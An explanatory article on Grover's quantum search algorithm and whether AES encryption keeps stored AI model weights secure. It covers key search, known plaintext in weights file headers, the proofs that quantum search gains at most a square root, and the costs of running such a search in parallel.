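# Grover's algorithm and the security of encrypted model weights

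## What protects a stored model, and what a quantum computer threatens

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer find one marked item among N unsorted possibilities in roughly √N steps, while an ordinary computer needs a number of steps proportional to N. Quantum computers calculate with quantum states instead of plain zeros and ones. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), a survey by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, compares them to graphics cards because both are very good at a few kinds of computation but worse than ordinary machines at most everyday ones. When the N possibilities are secret keys, Grover's algorithm can be used to attack encryption, including the encryption that protects the weights of AI models.

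### Model weights and their three states

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training sets their values, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model. Know-how leaks through conversations and documents, while weights form a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few secured servers. This makes weights well suited to encryption.

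An earlier RAND study of how to secure weights (2024) put the storage needs of frontier models in the terabytes. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the file needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what anyone does with them.

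Weights are in storage while they sit on a disk or in a backup. They are in transfer while one machine sends them to another, such as from a training cluster to the data centre that will serve customers. They are in use while a processor holds them in memory to compute with them. Encryption ordinarily protects weights only in storage and transfer. The processor needs the unencrypted numbers, so software decrypts them first, and a longer key gives the copy in memory no extra protection.

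RAND's benchmarks follow the same division. The lowest of its five security levels requires at least 128-bit encryption, both in storage and across untrusted networks. Level 2 requires 256-bit encryption for stored weights and a key management system, so that keys are not left in readable form. Protection for weights in use appears only at level 4, through confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside an isolated part of the chip. In mid-2024, RAND considered that technology promising but not ready for production.

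### Symmetric encryption and hash functions

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. The standard symmetric cipher is AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose through a public competition opened in 1997. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) describes AES as a block cipher, a family of permutations of fixed-length blocks from which the key selects one. Each permutation maps every possible input block to a different output block, so anyone with the key can reverse it.

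The blocks are 128 bits (16 bytes) long whatever the length of the key, so a one-terabyte weights file comes to some 62 billion of them. AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid, combines the grid with a first portion of key material, and then puts it through a series of rounds. In each round the cipher

- replaces every byte with another from a fixed substitution table,
- shifts the last three rows of the grid sideways by different distances,
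- mixes the bytes within each column (the last round leaves this out),
- combines the result with a fresh round key, which it derives from the main key.

AES-128 uses a 128-bit key and runs 10 rounds, while AES-256 runs 14. The substitutions and mixing make each output bit depend on the whole key. The design aims to leave an attacker no better method than key search, which means trying keys until one encrypts a known plaintext to its known ciphertext. Known plaintext is usually easy to get because many file formats begin with a predictable header.

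A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long for SHA-256. It uses no key and does not hide the file's contents. An operator who has recorded the fingerprint of a weights file can compute it again after copying the file to detect any alteration. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft NIST guideline, lists two properties that an approved hash function must have. It must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint (preimage resistance) or to find any two inputs that share a fingerprint (collision resistance).

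### Public-key cryptography

Symmetric encryption requires both ends of a connection to have the same key, but two machines that have never communicated can't safely share one with symmetric encryption alone. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each party a private key to keep and a public key to hand out. Deriving the public key from the private key is quick, but ordinary computers can't feasibly do the reverse at the key sizes in use.

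Key exchange is one use of such pairs. In the Diffie-Hellman method, each side combines its own private key with the other side's public key, and both get the same secret value. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public keys cannot compute it. The two machines derive an AES key from that secret and use it to encrypt their traffic. The other use is signing. The holder of a private key uses it to compute a signature from a file's hash. Only the holder can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key.

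Most public-key cryptography relies on the difficulty of two mathematical problems. An RSA public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and an attacker who can factor it can compute the private key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a point on a curve, which the owner computes by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. An attacker has to work out that secret number to get the private key.

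### Bits of security

Cryptographers compare these different systems by the work it takes to break them. NIST defines a system as having S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. This figure is based on the best known attack, so it can fall if someone finds a better one.

For a sound symmetric cipher facing an ordinary computer, the bits of security equal the key length, but this isn't true of other kinds of cryptography. SHA-256 offers 128 bits of security against collisions, because an attacker can expect to find two inputs with the same fingerprint after trying about the square root of the number of possible fingerprints. RSA needs far longer keys because factoring a number is much easier than trying every private key. In Barker and Barker's tables, a 3,072-bit RSA key gives 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, and 256 bits of security requires a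 15,360-bit key.

Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda considers a processor that tests one key every five nanoseconds. It would take about 3,000 years to try all 2^64 keys of a 64-bit cipher, but 65,536 such processors working in parallel would finish in 16 days. At the same speed, a billion processors would need around 54 trillion years to try all 2^128 keys of a 128-bit cipher, some 4,000 times the age of the universe. Going from 128 bits to 256 multiplies the work by another 2^128, so the billion processors would need about 2 × 10^52 years.

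### Shor's algorithm and Grover's

Shor's algorithm is a quantum method that breaks RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography by finding a repeating pattern in each. In a small RSA example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a period of four. Half a period in, the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers also require calculating a greatest common divisor, and some starting bases fail and have to be replaced. For an RSA key of realistic size, the period is too long for any ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process a vast range of exponents in superposition and use interference to find the period, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the key. Elliptic curves have a similar pattern in a function of two inputs, and the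 private key can be calculated from its period.

Regenscheid (2026), presenting NIST's transition plans, lists the standards vulnerable to quantum computers: RSA, Diffie-Hellman and MQV for key exchange, and RSA and the elliptic-curve schemes ECDSA and EdDSA for signatures. Lengthening the keys in these standards adds little protection, because each doubling only modestly increases the attacker's work. According to Cloudflare, quantum computers were still too weak in October 2025 to break any key in actual use. But earlier that year, the researcher Craig Gidney had cut the estimated size of a machine able to break 2,048-bit RSA from about 20 million qubits, the basic units of quantum hardware, to under a million.

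Grover's algorithm requires only a circuit that tests whether a candidate key is correct. It doesn't rely on any pattern, so an attacker can use it against any cipher, however thoroughly the cipher scrambles its data. However, its speedup is much smaller, since searching N possible keys still takes about π/4 × √N tests, compared with up to N without it.

### Two common errors

Most encrypted connections begin with a public-key exchange. An eavesdropper can record the whole session now, keep it until a large quantum computer exists ("harvest now, decrypt later"), then use Shor's algorithm on the exchange to recover the AES key and read everything that followed. This attack obtains the key without breaking AES itself. The victim often couldn't tell the difference, so it is understandable that some people mistakenly believe quantum computers break all encryption.

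Security tables may encourage the same mistake. They rate 3,072-bit RSA, 256-bit elliptic curves and AES-128 alike at 128 bits, but those ratings assume an ordinary computer. A reader who hears that a quantum computer will break RSA could reasonably expect it to break AES-128 too. Barker and Barker note that a quantum computer could break the public-key methods with relatively few resources compared with a key search on a 128-bit block cipher. Shor's algorithm does not work against AES, in which nobody has found a comparable period.

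The other error is the claim that quantum computers halve the effective length of every key. Half the bits is only a lower bound on security, because it leaves out most of the work in an attack. Grover's algorithm searches 2^256 keys in about 2^128 steps, which would mean 128 bits of security if each step counted as one operation. NIST's own FAQ, which Valsorda quotes, concedes that at face value the algorithm lets an attacker tackle keys up to twice as long as before. But each step has to run the whole cipher as a quantum circuit, and the steps have to follow one another, so an attacker cannot divide them among machines without losing part of the speedup. An ordinary key search has no such limit, as the 65,536 processors showed. There is some dispute about how much the omitted work matters for 128-bit keys. Hash functions probably add to the confusion, because their security against collisions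 is half the output length even without a quantum computer.

### The argument for stored weights

An attacker who has copied an encrypted weights file may already own a large quantum computer, or may keep the file until they do, so the encryption has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing. The argument that AES-256 is enough depends on four premises, all of which must be true.

1. **The best quantum attack on AES is search.** This is a claim about the state of cryptanalysis, and a single discovery could overturn it, as Shor's did for RSA. NIST expects its symmetric standards to offer significant resistance to quantum attack, and uses key search on AES-128 as a yardstick for judging new public-key methods. Its FAQ attaches a condition to the advice on AES, however: that no new weakness turns up in the cipher, whether to classical or quantum methods.

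2. **Search gains at most a square root.** Here the claim is mathematical. It covers every quantum algorithm that learns about the key only by testing candidates, including algorithms nobody has thought of yet, so it needs a proof. The failure of researchers to improve on Grover would not be enough.

3. **That gain leaves AES-256 out of reach.** A square root still leaves about 2^128 tests in sequence. Whether anyone could carry them out depends on the size of the AES circuit and the speed of the hardware, and on how long an attacker can keep a quantum computer running without a fault.

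4. **The attacker cannot get the key another way.** Barker and Barker give a rule for this: a key is no stronger than the weakest process that has handled it. Their example is a 256-bit key that somebody encrypts under AES-128 for safekeeping, which leaves it with 128 bits of security even though it goes on working with AES-256. Under the same rule, a key that has passed through RSA is exposed to Shor's algorithm. They also warn that breaking into a system may take less time and fewer resources than attacking its cryptography, and RAND makes a related point about weights: a second, less secure copy is enough for a thief, however well the first is protected.

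## How Grover's algorithm searches for a key

Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, illustrates the search problem with a phone directory that lists N names in random order. An ordinary computer has to look at N/2 names to have a probability of one half of finding a particular person, because ruling out one name doesn't show which of the others is right. Key search has the same form, with possible keys in place of names and a test function f that returns 1 for the right key and 0 for every other key.

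Grover's algorithm uses the same test function. It first puts the machine in a state where every key is equally likely to be read out. It then repeats a pair of operations that makes the right key more and more likely, and finally reads out a key.

### Superposition and amplitude

An ordinary register of k bits holds one of the 2^k possible keys. A register of k qubits can be in a superposition, which assigns each key a number called an amplitude. Measuring the register produces a single key, and the probability of getting a particular key is the square of its amplitude, so the squares add up to 1. Measurement also destroys the superposition, so nobody can read out a second key.

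Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. An amplitude of −0.5 gives the same 25% chance as an amplitude of 0.5, but the two cancel when an operation adds them. Physicists call this interference, and the whole algorithm depends on it.

To set up the search, the attacker starts with k qubits at 0 and applies a Hadamard gate to each, an operation Grover compares to a fair coin flip. Every key then has the same amplitude, 1/√N. For a 256-bit key, this takes only 256 gates and gives each key an amplitude of 2^−128.

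Running the test circuit once on the superposition computes f for every key, so there is some truth in the common statement that a quantum computer "tries all keys at once", and in Grover's similar summary that a quantum system can examine several names simultaneously. But measuring at this point returns only one random key and its test result, which is almost certainly 0. The chance of getting the right key is 1/N, the same as for an ordinary computer that guesses one key. The rest of the algorithm makes the right key's amplitude large before the measurement.

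### One Grover iteration

Each iteration begins with the oracle, the circuit that tests whether a candidate key is the right one. It flips the sign of the right key's amplitude and leaves the other amplitudes unchanged. When a key passes the test, the circuit records the result by swapping the 0 and 1 of an extra qubit, which the attacker has prepared with an amplitude of 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Swapping these two amplitudes is the same as multiplying both by −1, so the right key's amplitude changes sign.

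The circuit can single out the correct key without the attacker knowing it, because recognising the key only requires a way of checking it. Similarly, someone can check whether a key opens a lock without knowing beforehand which key on the ring fits.

Grover notes that the oracle must leave no trace in the machine of which state it examined, since any trace would stop the amplitudes from interfering. The circuit therefore runs its calculation forwards to get the answer and then backwards to erase the intermediate values, which roughly doubles the work in each iteration.

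At this stage the right key is still no more likely than before, because squaring an amplitude removes its sign. The second operation, a reflection about the mean, turns the difference in sign into a difference in size. It moves every amplitude to the opposite side of the average, keeping the same distance from it, so that

new amplitude = 2 × mean − old amplitude.

When N is large, the wrong keys' amplitudes are almost exactly at the mean, so the reflection barely changes them. The right key's amplitude is −1/√N, about 2/√N below the mean, and the reflection moves it to about 2/√N above the mean, or roughly 3/√N. The reflection requires no information about the key. Its circuit applies the Hadamard gates again, changes the sign of every state except the one with all qubits at 0, and applies the Hadamard gates a third time.

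Early in the search, each iteration of Grover's algorithm adds about 2/√N to the right key's amplitude, so it takes on the order of √N iterations to bring the amplitude, and with it the probability of success, close to 1. An ordinary search adds 1/N to the probability of success with each test, so it needs on the order of N tests.

### A search among eight keys

A three-bit key has eight possible values, few enough to follow every amplitude. Each amplitude starts at 1/√8, or about 0.354, which gives each key a 12.5% chance of being measured.

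The oracle changes the right key's amplitude to −0.354, which makes the mean of all eight amplitudes 0.265. The reflection subtracts each amplitude from twice the mean, so each wrong key's amplitude becomes 0.530 − 0.354 = 0.177 and the right key's becomes 0.530 + 0.354 = 0.884. Squaring 0.884 gives a 78% chance of measuring the right key.

In the second iteration, the oracle flips the right key's amplitude from 0.884 to −0.884, which lowers the mean to 0.044. The reflection then raises the right key's amplitude to 0.972 and lowers each wrong key's to −0.088. A measurement at this point has a 95% chance of finding the right key.

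A third iteration lowers the chance of measuring the right key. After the sign flip, all eight amplitudes are negative, and their mean is −0.199. The right key's amplitude then becomes 0.575, while each wrong key's amplitude grows in size to −0.309.

| Iterations | Amplitude of the right key | Amplitude of each wrong key | Chance of measuring the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
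| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33% |

After a fourth iteration the chance would be about 1%, far worse than a random guess.

### The geometry, and when to stop

The rise and fall in the table are easier to understand as a rotation. The wrong keys always have the same amplitude as each other, so two directions are enough to describe the state, and it can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet. The vertical direction stands for the right key and the horizontal direction for an equal mixture of all the wrong ones. The arrow's height is the amplitude of the right key.

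At the start, the arrow points at a small angle θ above the horizontal, where sin θ = 1/√N. The oracle mirrors it in the horizontal axis, taking it to −θ. The reflection about the mean then mirrors it in the line along which the arrow first pointed, which takes it from −θ to 3θ. Every later iteration also turns the arrow by 2θ, so after j iterations its angle is (2j+1)θ. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, derived the exact chance of success from this:

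probability of success after j iterations = sin²((2j+1)θ).

For eight keys, θ is 20.7°. The arrow starts at that angle and moves to 62.1°, 103.5° and 144.9° after one, two and three iterations. Success would be certain at 90°, and two iterations bring the arrow closest to it. For four keys, θ is 30°, so one iteration brings the arrow to 90° and always finds the key.

The attacker should stop when (2j+1)θ is as close as possible to π/2. For large N, θ is about 1/√N, so the best number of iterations is about (π/4)√N. Boyer and colleagues proved that rounding π/(4θ) down to a whole number keeps the chance of failure to at most 1/N. With 2^20 keys, about a million, 804 iterations make success almost certain. An ordinary search would take about 524,000 tests on average.

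The stopping point matters because the attacker can't measure the state partway through without destroying it. Grover had shown that some number of iterations below √(2N) gives at least a 50% chance of success, but Boyer and colleagues pointed out that running √(2N) iterations gives a chance below 9.5%. After (π/2)√N iterations, twice the best number, the arrow has passed the vertical and is almost flat on the other side, so the chance is close to zero.

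Stopping early is less harmful. Half the best number of iterations gives a 50% chance of finding the key, but a tenth gives only about 2.4%, because the chance at first grows with the square of the running time. Boyer and colleagues found that stopping after about 0.583√N iterations, when the chance is 84%, and starting again after a failure takes about 0.690√N iterations on average, 12% fewer than a full run. Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC*, consider this a poor choice for an attacker with limited running time. If the first attempt fails, the second brings the total to 1.166√N iterations, compared with 0.785√N for a single full run.

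### The test for an AES key

For an attack on AES, suppose the attacker has one block of plaintext m and the ciphertext c that the unknown key produced from it. The test function is then

f(K) = 1 if encrypting m under K gives c, and f(K) = 0 otherwise.

Grassl, Langenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Grover's algorithm to AES*, turned this into a quantum circuit that encrypts m under the candidate key and compares the result with c. The superposition exists only in the attacker's machine. The attacker needs nothing further from the key's owner, who may never learn of the attack.

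A single block isn't enough to identify a 256-bit key, because there are 2^256 keys but only 2^128 possible ciphertext blocks. If AES behaves like a random function of its key, each wrong key has a 2^−128 chance of also turning m into c, so about 2^128 wrong keys will pass the test. Jaques and colleagues call these spurious keys. They would shorten the search to roughly 2^64 iterations, but the measurement is equally likely to return any key that passes, so the attacker would get the right one about once in 2^128 runs.

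The remedy is to require a match on several different blocks. Each additional block divides the expected number of spurious keys by 2^128, so a search for a k-bit key with r blocks leaves about 2^(k − 128r) of them. With two blocks, a 256-bit search leaves one spurious key on average, and according to Jaques and colleagues the chance that it leaves none is only 37%. A third block reduces the expected number to 2^−128, which makes the key almost certainly unique. A 128-bit search also leaves one spurious key on average with one block, so it needs two.

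*On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery* (Sarah D. and Peter C., 2024), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also uses two blocks for AES-128 and three for AES-256 when a single machine does the search. Fewer blocks can be enough when many machines each search part of the keys, because most spurious keys then fall in a different part from the right one. Grassl and colleagues had asked for three blocks for AES-128 and five for AES-256. Jaques and colleagues attribute the difference to a counting error in that earlier estimate, which included harmless pairs of wrong keys that agree with each other but not with the right key.

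Spurious keys also change when the attacker should stop. If t keys pass the test, sin²θ equals t/N, and the best stopping point comes earlier, at about (π/4)√(N/t) iterations. With four passing keys, the arrow turns twice as fast as with one, so an attacker who planned for one would turn it past the vertical and back down to the horizontal. In the example with 2^20 keys, Boyer and colleagues calculate that 804 iterations would then succeed less than once in a million attempts.

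"Tight Bounds on Quantum Searching" also gives a method for searches where t, the number of matching keys, is unknown. It picks a random number of iterations below some limit, measures, checks the result, and raises the limit by a fifth after each failure. On average this takes less than four times as many iterations as a search with a known t. For AES it seems simpler to add another block to the test.

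### Known plaintext in a weights file

The attack therefore needs about three blocks of known plaintext, or 48 bytes of a file that may be a terabyte long. Weights files provide this plaintext because they start with a description of their contents, which must follow a fixed format for other software to load the model.

Safetensors, a common format for weights, is a good example. *Crate safetensors*, the documentation from Hugging Face, which designed the format, specifies that a file begins with eight bytes giving the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a notation for lists of names and values, and must start with an opening brace. It lists each tensor (a block of weights) with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The header can't be larger than 100 MB, so its length fits in the first four of the eight bytes, and the other four are zero in every valid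 file.

The text that follows is also easy to guess. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows the header of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It opens with a metadata entry giving the format as "pt", for the software library PyTorch, and then lists the first tensor. With no spaces between its elements, the text begins with these 33 characters:

`{"__metadata__":{"format":"pt"},"`

The predictable text falls into the file's first three AES blocks:

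- Bytes 1 to 16 contain the header length, with its four zero bytes, and then `{"__meta`.
- Bytes 17 to 32 are `data__":{"format`, so the attacker knows this block completely.
- Bytes 33 to 48 contain `":"pt"},"` and the first seven characters of a tensor's name.

The attacker knows 37 of these 48 bytes, or 296 bits, from the model's file format alone. The test can ignore the other 11 bytes. Each known bit halves the expected number of wrong keys that pass, so for a 256-bit key that number is 2^−40, or about one trillionth.

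Not every safetensors file starts exactly this way, because the metadata entry is optional and JSON permits extra spaces. But an attacker who knows the model's architecture could reconstruct much more of the header, including the tensor names and dimensions, and a published model from the same family might supply most of it.

GGUF, a format for running language models on consumer hardware, has similar regularities. Its files open with an identifying number, a version, the number of tensors and the number of descriptive entries, in that order, according to the University of Freiburg's *GGUF File Format*. *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' PRONOM registry of file formats, identifies such files by the letters "GGUF" in their first four bytes. The two counts are small numbers stored in eight bytes each, so most of those bytes are zero.

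A developer could remove the header before encrypting the file, but this would probably achieve little. The weights are far from random, so an attacker could test whether a decrypted portion looks like plausible numbers. Cryptographers also expect a cipher to remain secure even when the attacker knows some of the plaintext.

### The test in counter mode

The test described so far applies when AES encrypts each block of the file directly. Software generally doesn't do this, because identical blocks of plaintext would produce identical ciphertext and reveal a pattern. A common alternative is counter mode, which is also part of the widely used AES-GCM.

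In counter mode, AES encrypts a series of counter blocks rather than the weights themselves. Each block combines a value chosen for the file with a number that goes up by one from block to block, and the encrypted blocks form the keystream. The software combines the keystream with the plaintext by XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The value chosen for the file is not secret and is normally stored unencrypted beside it, since the owner needs it for decryption.

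Applying XOR twice with the same bits restores the original, so the attacker can combine a known piece of plaintext with its ciphertext to recover that piece of the keystream. The test function becomes

f(K) = 1 if, for every chosen block, encrypting the counter block under K gives plaintext XOR ciphertext.

The counter block replaces m, and the recovered keystream replaces c. Successive counter blocks always differ, so three consecutive blocks at the start of a file give three separate pairs. If the attacker knows only some of the plaintext bytes, the circuit compares only the corresponding keystream bytes.

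Counter mode makes uncertainty about the header easier to handle. An attacker who is unsure about a space or a metadata entry can have the circuit compare the same AES output with several possible keystreams, without running AES again for each guess.

### The number of iterations

The best point to stop the search is after (π/4)√N iterations, where N is the number of possible keys. That is (π/4) × 2^64, or about 1.4 × 10^19, iterations for a 128-bit key and (π/4) × 2^128, or about 2.7 × 10^38, for a 256-bit key. Sarah D. and Peter C. write these as 2^63.7 and 2^127.7. An ordinary search needs 2^(k−1) tests on average for a k-bit key, according to *Resource Constraint Estimation of In-Quantum Implementated Mini-AES* (2025), so it needs 2^127 tests for a 128-bit key and 2^255 for a 256-bit key.

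Adding one bit to the key multiplies the number of Grover iterations by only √2, or about 1.41, so it takes two extra bits to double the length of a quantum search.

Identifying the key with three blocks of known plaintext instead of one requires a larger oracle, because it has to encrypt all three under each candidate key and then undo the calculations. The circuit can process the blocks in parallel, but it has to run the iterations one after another because each starts from the state the previous one produced. For AES-256, each iteration rotates the state vector by only 2^−127 radians.

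## Why quantum search cannot do better than a square root

Grover's algorithm needs about √N iterations because each one turns the state by about 2/√N radians. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it learns about the key only by running the test function. According to *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm*, they had this result before Grover found his algorithm. Their published version cites Grover to show that an algorithm can reach the limit.

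### How far one query can move the state

Each use of the test function is a query. The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm. In the real run, the test function returns 1 only for the right key, y. In the dummy run, it returns 0 for every key. The dummy run contains no information about y, so its final measurement can produce y only by luck. An algorithm that reliably finds y must therefore end the two runs in clearly different states.

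As before, each state is an arrow of length 1, and the distance between the tips of two arrows shows how different the states are. Identical states are at distance 0. Arrows at right angles are √2 apart, and a suitable measurement can always distinguish them. The steps between queries are the same in both runs and act as rotations, so they move both arrows without changing the distance between them. Only the queries can increase that distance.

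We can see how much each query contributes by considering a chain of runs of an algorithm that makes T queries. The first run uses the real function throughout. The second uses the dummy function for its first query and the real one afterwards, the third uses the dummy for its first two queries, and so on until the last run uses only the dummy.

Neighbouring runs in this chain differ in a single query. Up to that query both have used only the dummy function, so they are in the same state. If that state gives y an amplitude of a, the real function changes it to −a while the dummy function leaves it unchanged, which puts the arrows 2a apart. Both runs then go through the same operations, so they also finish 2a apart.

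Since the squares of the amplitudes can't add up to more than 1, an algorithm can favour some keys only at the expense of others, and nothing in the dummy run indicates which key to favour. For a typical key, a is therefore at most about 1/√N, and each query contributes no more than about 2/√N. Adding up the links in the chain gives

distance between the real and dummy runs after T queries ≤ 2T/√N.

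After T queries, the squared distance, averaged over all N possible keys, is at most 4T²/N. The algorithm therefore needs at least √(N/2) queries, or about 0.71√N, to reach a distance of √2.

The same argument explains why the speedup is quadratic. The chance of success depends on the square of the distance, so it is about 4T²/N while T is small, compared with T/N for an ordinary search. With 2^20 keys, 100 ordinary tests have a 0.01% chance of finding the right one, while 100 Grover iterations have a 3.8% chance. With only one query, the quantum computer's chance is four times as good. Bennett and colleagues point out that a single query could make a large difference only if much of the amplitude were already on y, which would require knowing where y is.

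For a 256-bit key, even 2^100 quantum queries would give a success probability of only about 2^−54, or one in 18 quadrillion.

### Zalka's exact result

A lower bound of 0.71√N is slightly below the 0.785√N iterations that Grover's algorithm uses. *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) notes that bounds of this kind did not rule out an algorithm that was, say, 10% faster. Zalka ruled this out in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* by proving that, for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm gives the highest possible chance of finding the key. The 2008 paper later gave a second proof.

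The gap came from adding the queries' contributions as if they all pointed in the same direction. Because the arrows have a fixed length, their tips move on the surface of a sphere and can't move in a straight line between states. Two arrows at right angles are √2 (about 1.41) apart in a straight line, but the path along the surface is a quarter circle of length π/2 (about 1.57). Dividing these lengths by 2/√N gives 0.71√N and 0.785√N queries. Zalka showed that no algorithm can do better than covering the arc in equal steps, which is what Grover's algorithm does.

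The proofs count only queries. They allow an algorithm unlimited memory and computation between queries, so extra qubits or faster processing can't reduce the number of queries it needs. Zalka's result also covers algorithms that measure some qubits partway through and use the results to choose the next step, because extra quantum hardware could handle those choices without adding queries.

*Hybrid Quantum-Classical Search Algorithms* (2022) proves that an attacker who combines quantum and classical queries still needs on the order of √N quantum queries, unless they make on the order of N classical ones. For AES-256, ruling out 2^100 keys with ordinary computers would leave almost all of the 2^256 keys still to search.

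However, the algorithm with the fewest queries doesn't always finish first. *Palindromic structure of depth-efficient quantum search algorithms* (2026) uses simpler reflections that act on only some of the qubits, and reports about 40% fewer sequential steps in one case. But the number of queries can't fall below Zalka's limit, so these designs can save at most the time that Grover's algorithm spends on its reflections. In an attack on AES, that time is probably a small part of each iteration, because the oracle has to run the whole cipher.

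### What the proofs leave open

All these results treat the test function as a black box, which the attacker can run but not look inside. A real attacker knows everything about AES except the key, since NIST published the design. Bennett and colleagues were studying NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check once found. They stress that a fast quantum algorithm for such problems could still exist, because their result rules out only fast algorithms that ignore how the checking works.

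The proofs therefore do not cover an attack that uses the inner structure of AES. *Quantum Attacks on AES* (Jaques, 2024), a set of conference slides, gives examples of what a "structureless" analysis excludes. These include differential and linear cryptanalysis, which exploit statistical regularities in a cipher, and the quantum versions of both.

Shor's algorithm doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it relies on a repeating pattern in the function it queries. That pattern lets a query reveal something about many inputs together. A black box that returns 1 for one key and 0 for all the others has no such pattern.

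The bound also assumes that all N keys are equally likely. If a faulty random number generator can produce only 2^60 different 256-bit keys, an attacker who knows about the fault can search those in fewer than 2^30 iterations. The proofs still hold, with N equal to 2^60 instead of 2^256.

### The price of running in parallel

Suppose an attacker has S quantum computers and gives each an equal share of the keys. Each machine searches N/S keys, which takes

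(π/4)√(N/S) iterations.

A single machine would need √S times as many, so the S machines finish only √S times sooner. Since all of them run for that long, the total number of iterations is

S × (π/4)√(N/S) = (π/4)√(NS),

which is √S times the total for a single machine. An ordinary search has no such penalty: checking all N keys takes N tests, however many machines share them.

Valsorda works this through for 65,536 (2^16) machines. On one machine, an ordinary search of a 64-bit key and a quantum search of a 128-bit key both take about 2^64 steps, leaving out the factor of π/4. If 2^16 ordinary processors share the 64-bit search, each tests 2^48 keys and the total remains 2^64. If 2^16 quantum computers share the 128-bit search, each has 2^112 keys to search and needs 2^56 iterations, so the total rises to 2^72, which is 256 times as many as on one machine. The same calculation for a 256-bit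 key gives the last two rows of the table.

| Search | Machines | Keys per machine | Steps per machine | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64-bit key | 1 | 2^64 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| Ordinary, 64-bit key | 2^16 | 2^48 | 2^48 | 2^64 |
| Quantum, 128-bit key | 1 | 2^128 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| Quantum, 128-bit key | 2^16 | 2^112 | 2^56 | 2^72 |
| Quantum, 256-bit key | 1 | 2^256 | 2^128 | 2^128 |
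| Quantum, 256-bit key | 2^16 | 2^240 | 2^120 | 2^136 |

Sarah D. and Peter C. explain that an attacker who wants to finish a quantum search S times sooner needs S² machines, so cutting a search from a thousand years to one year would take a million of them.

Zalka proved that an attacker can't do better than giving each machine its own share of the keys, even by linking the machines so that they make entangled queries together. Simultaneous queries about the right key belong to different parts of the superposition, so their contributions are at right angles to one another, and the combined length of S contributions grows only with √S. T rounds of S simultaneous queries can therefore search a number of keys proportional to ST², the same as S separate machines. If simultaneous contributions added up in the way that successive ones do, the number would be proportional to S²T².

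In each quantum row of the table, the total number of iterations is N divided by the number that one machine runs in sequence. For the 128-bit key, that is 2^128 divided by 2^56, or 2^72. The longer each machine can run without a break, the fewer iterations the attack needs overall.

### Splitting the keys or shortening the runs

The attacker could also have every machine search all the keys but stop early, after 1/√S of the iterations in a full search. Each machine then has a smaller chance of success, but the attack needs only one of them to succeed. Jaques and colleagues calculated that the chance of at least one success is 96.1% for two machines and 94.5% for three, and that it falls towards 91.5% as the number of machines grows.

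Splitting the keys among the machines gives a chance close to 100% of finding the right one, for the same number of machines and iterations. A split puts the right key in exactly one machine's share, whereas machines that all search the same keys sometimes find it twice and sometimes miss it altogether. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications to parallel search* (2026) examines a mixed scheme based on partial search, which finds only some of the key's bits. For two machines, it takes more iterations on average than splitting the keys.

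Short runs over the whole key space are also inefficient on a single machine. Two runs of half the full length find the key 75% of the time, and ten runs of a tenth of the length find it only about 22% of the time.

### Interrupted runs

An ordinary key search can resume after an interruption such as a power cut, because the program records the last key it tried.

A Grover search can't keep such a record. All its progress is in the amplitudes, which a measurement would destroy, and no one can copy an unknown quantum state. Sarah D. and Peter C. point out that if an attacker pauses the search, the hardware must preserve the quantum state until the search resumes. If the state is lost, the search has to start again. The machine also has to keep running during the pause. In the surface code, which Jaques considers currently the most practical form of error correction, it has to repeat its measurements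 thousands or millions of times per second.

*Quantum-classical algorithm interpolation for spatial search* (2026) describes how an attacker who expects interruptions can divide the keys into blocks small enough to search in one run. Suppose a machine can hold its state for only a tenth of the time a full search takes. It can search a hundredth of the keys in each run, so the attacker may need 100 runs, which together take ten times as long as one unbroken search. If the machine can hold its state for only a hundredth of the full search time, the attacker may need 10,000 runs, which together take 100 times as long.

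No strategy can do better than this by more than a constant factor. *Hybrid Decision Trees* (Sun and Zheng, 2019) first proved that if the machine measures all its qubits after at most q queries, the search needs on the order of √N + N/q queries in total. *Tight bounds for hybrid quantum-classical query algorithms* (Ambainis, Gilyén and Kokainis, 2026) proved the same bound by a more general method. In its model, the attacker can plan each run using the results of all the earlier ones.

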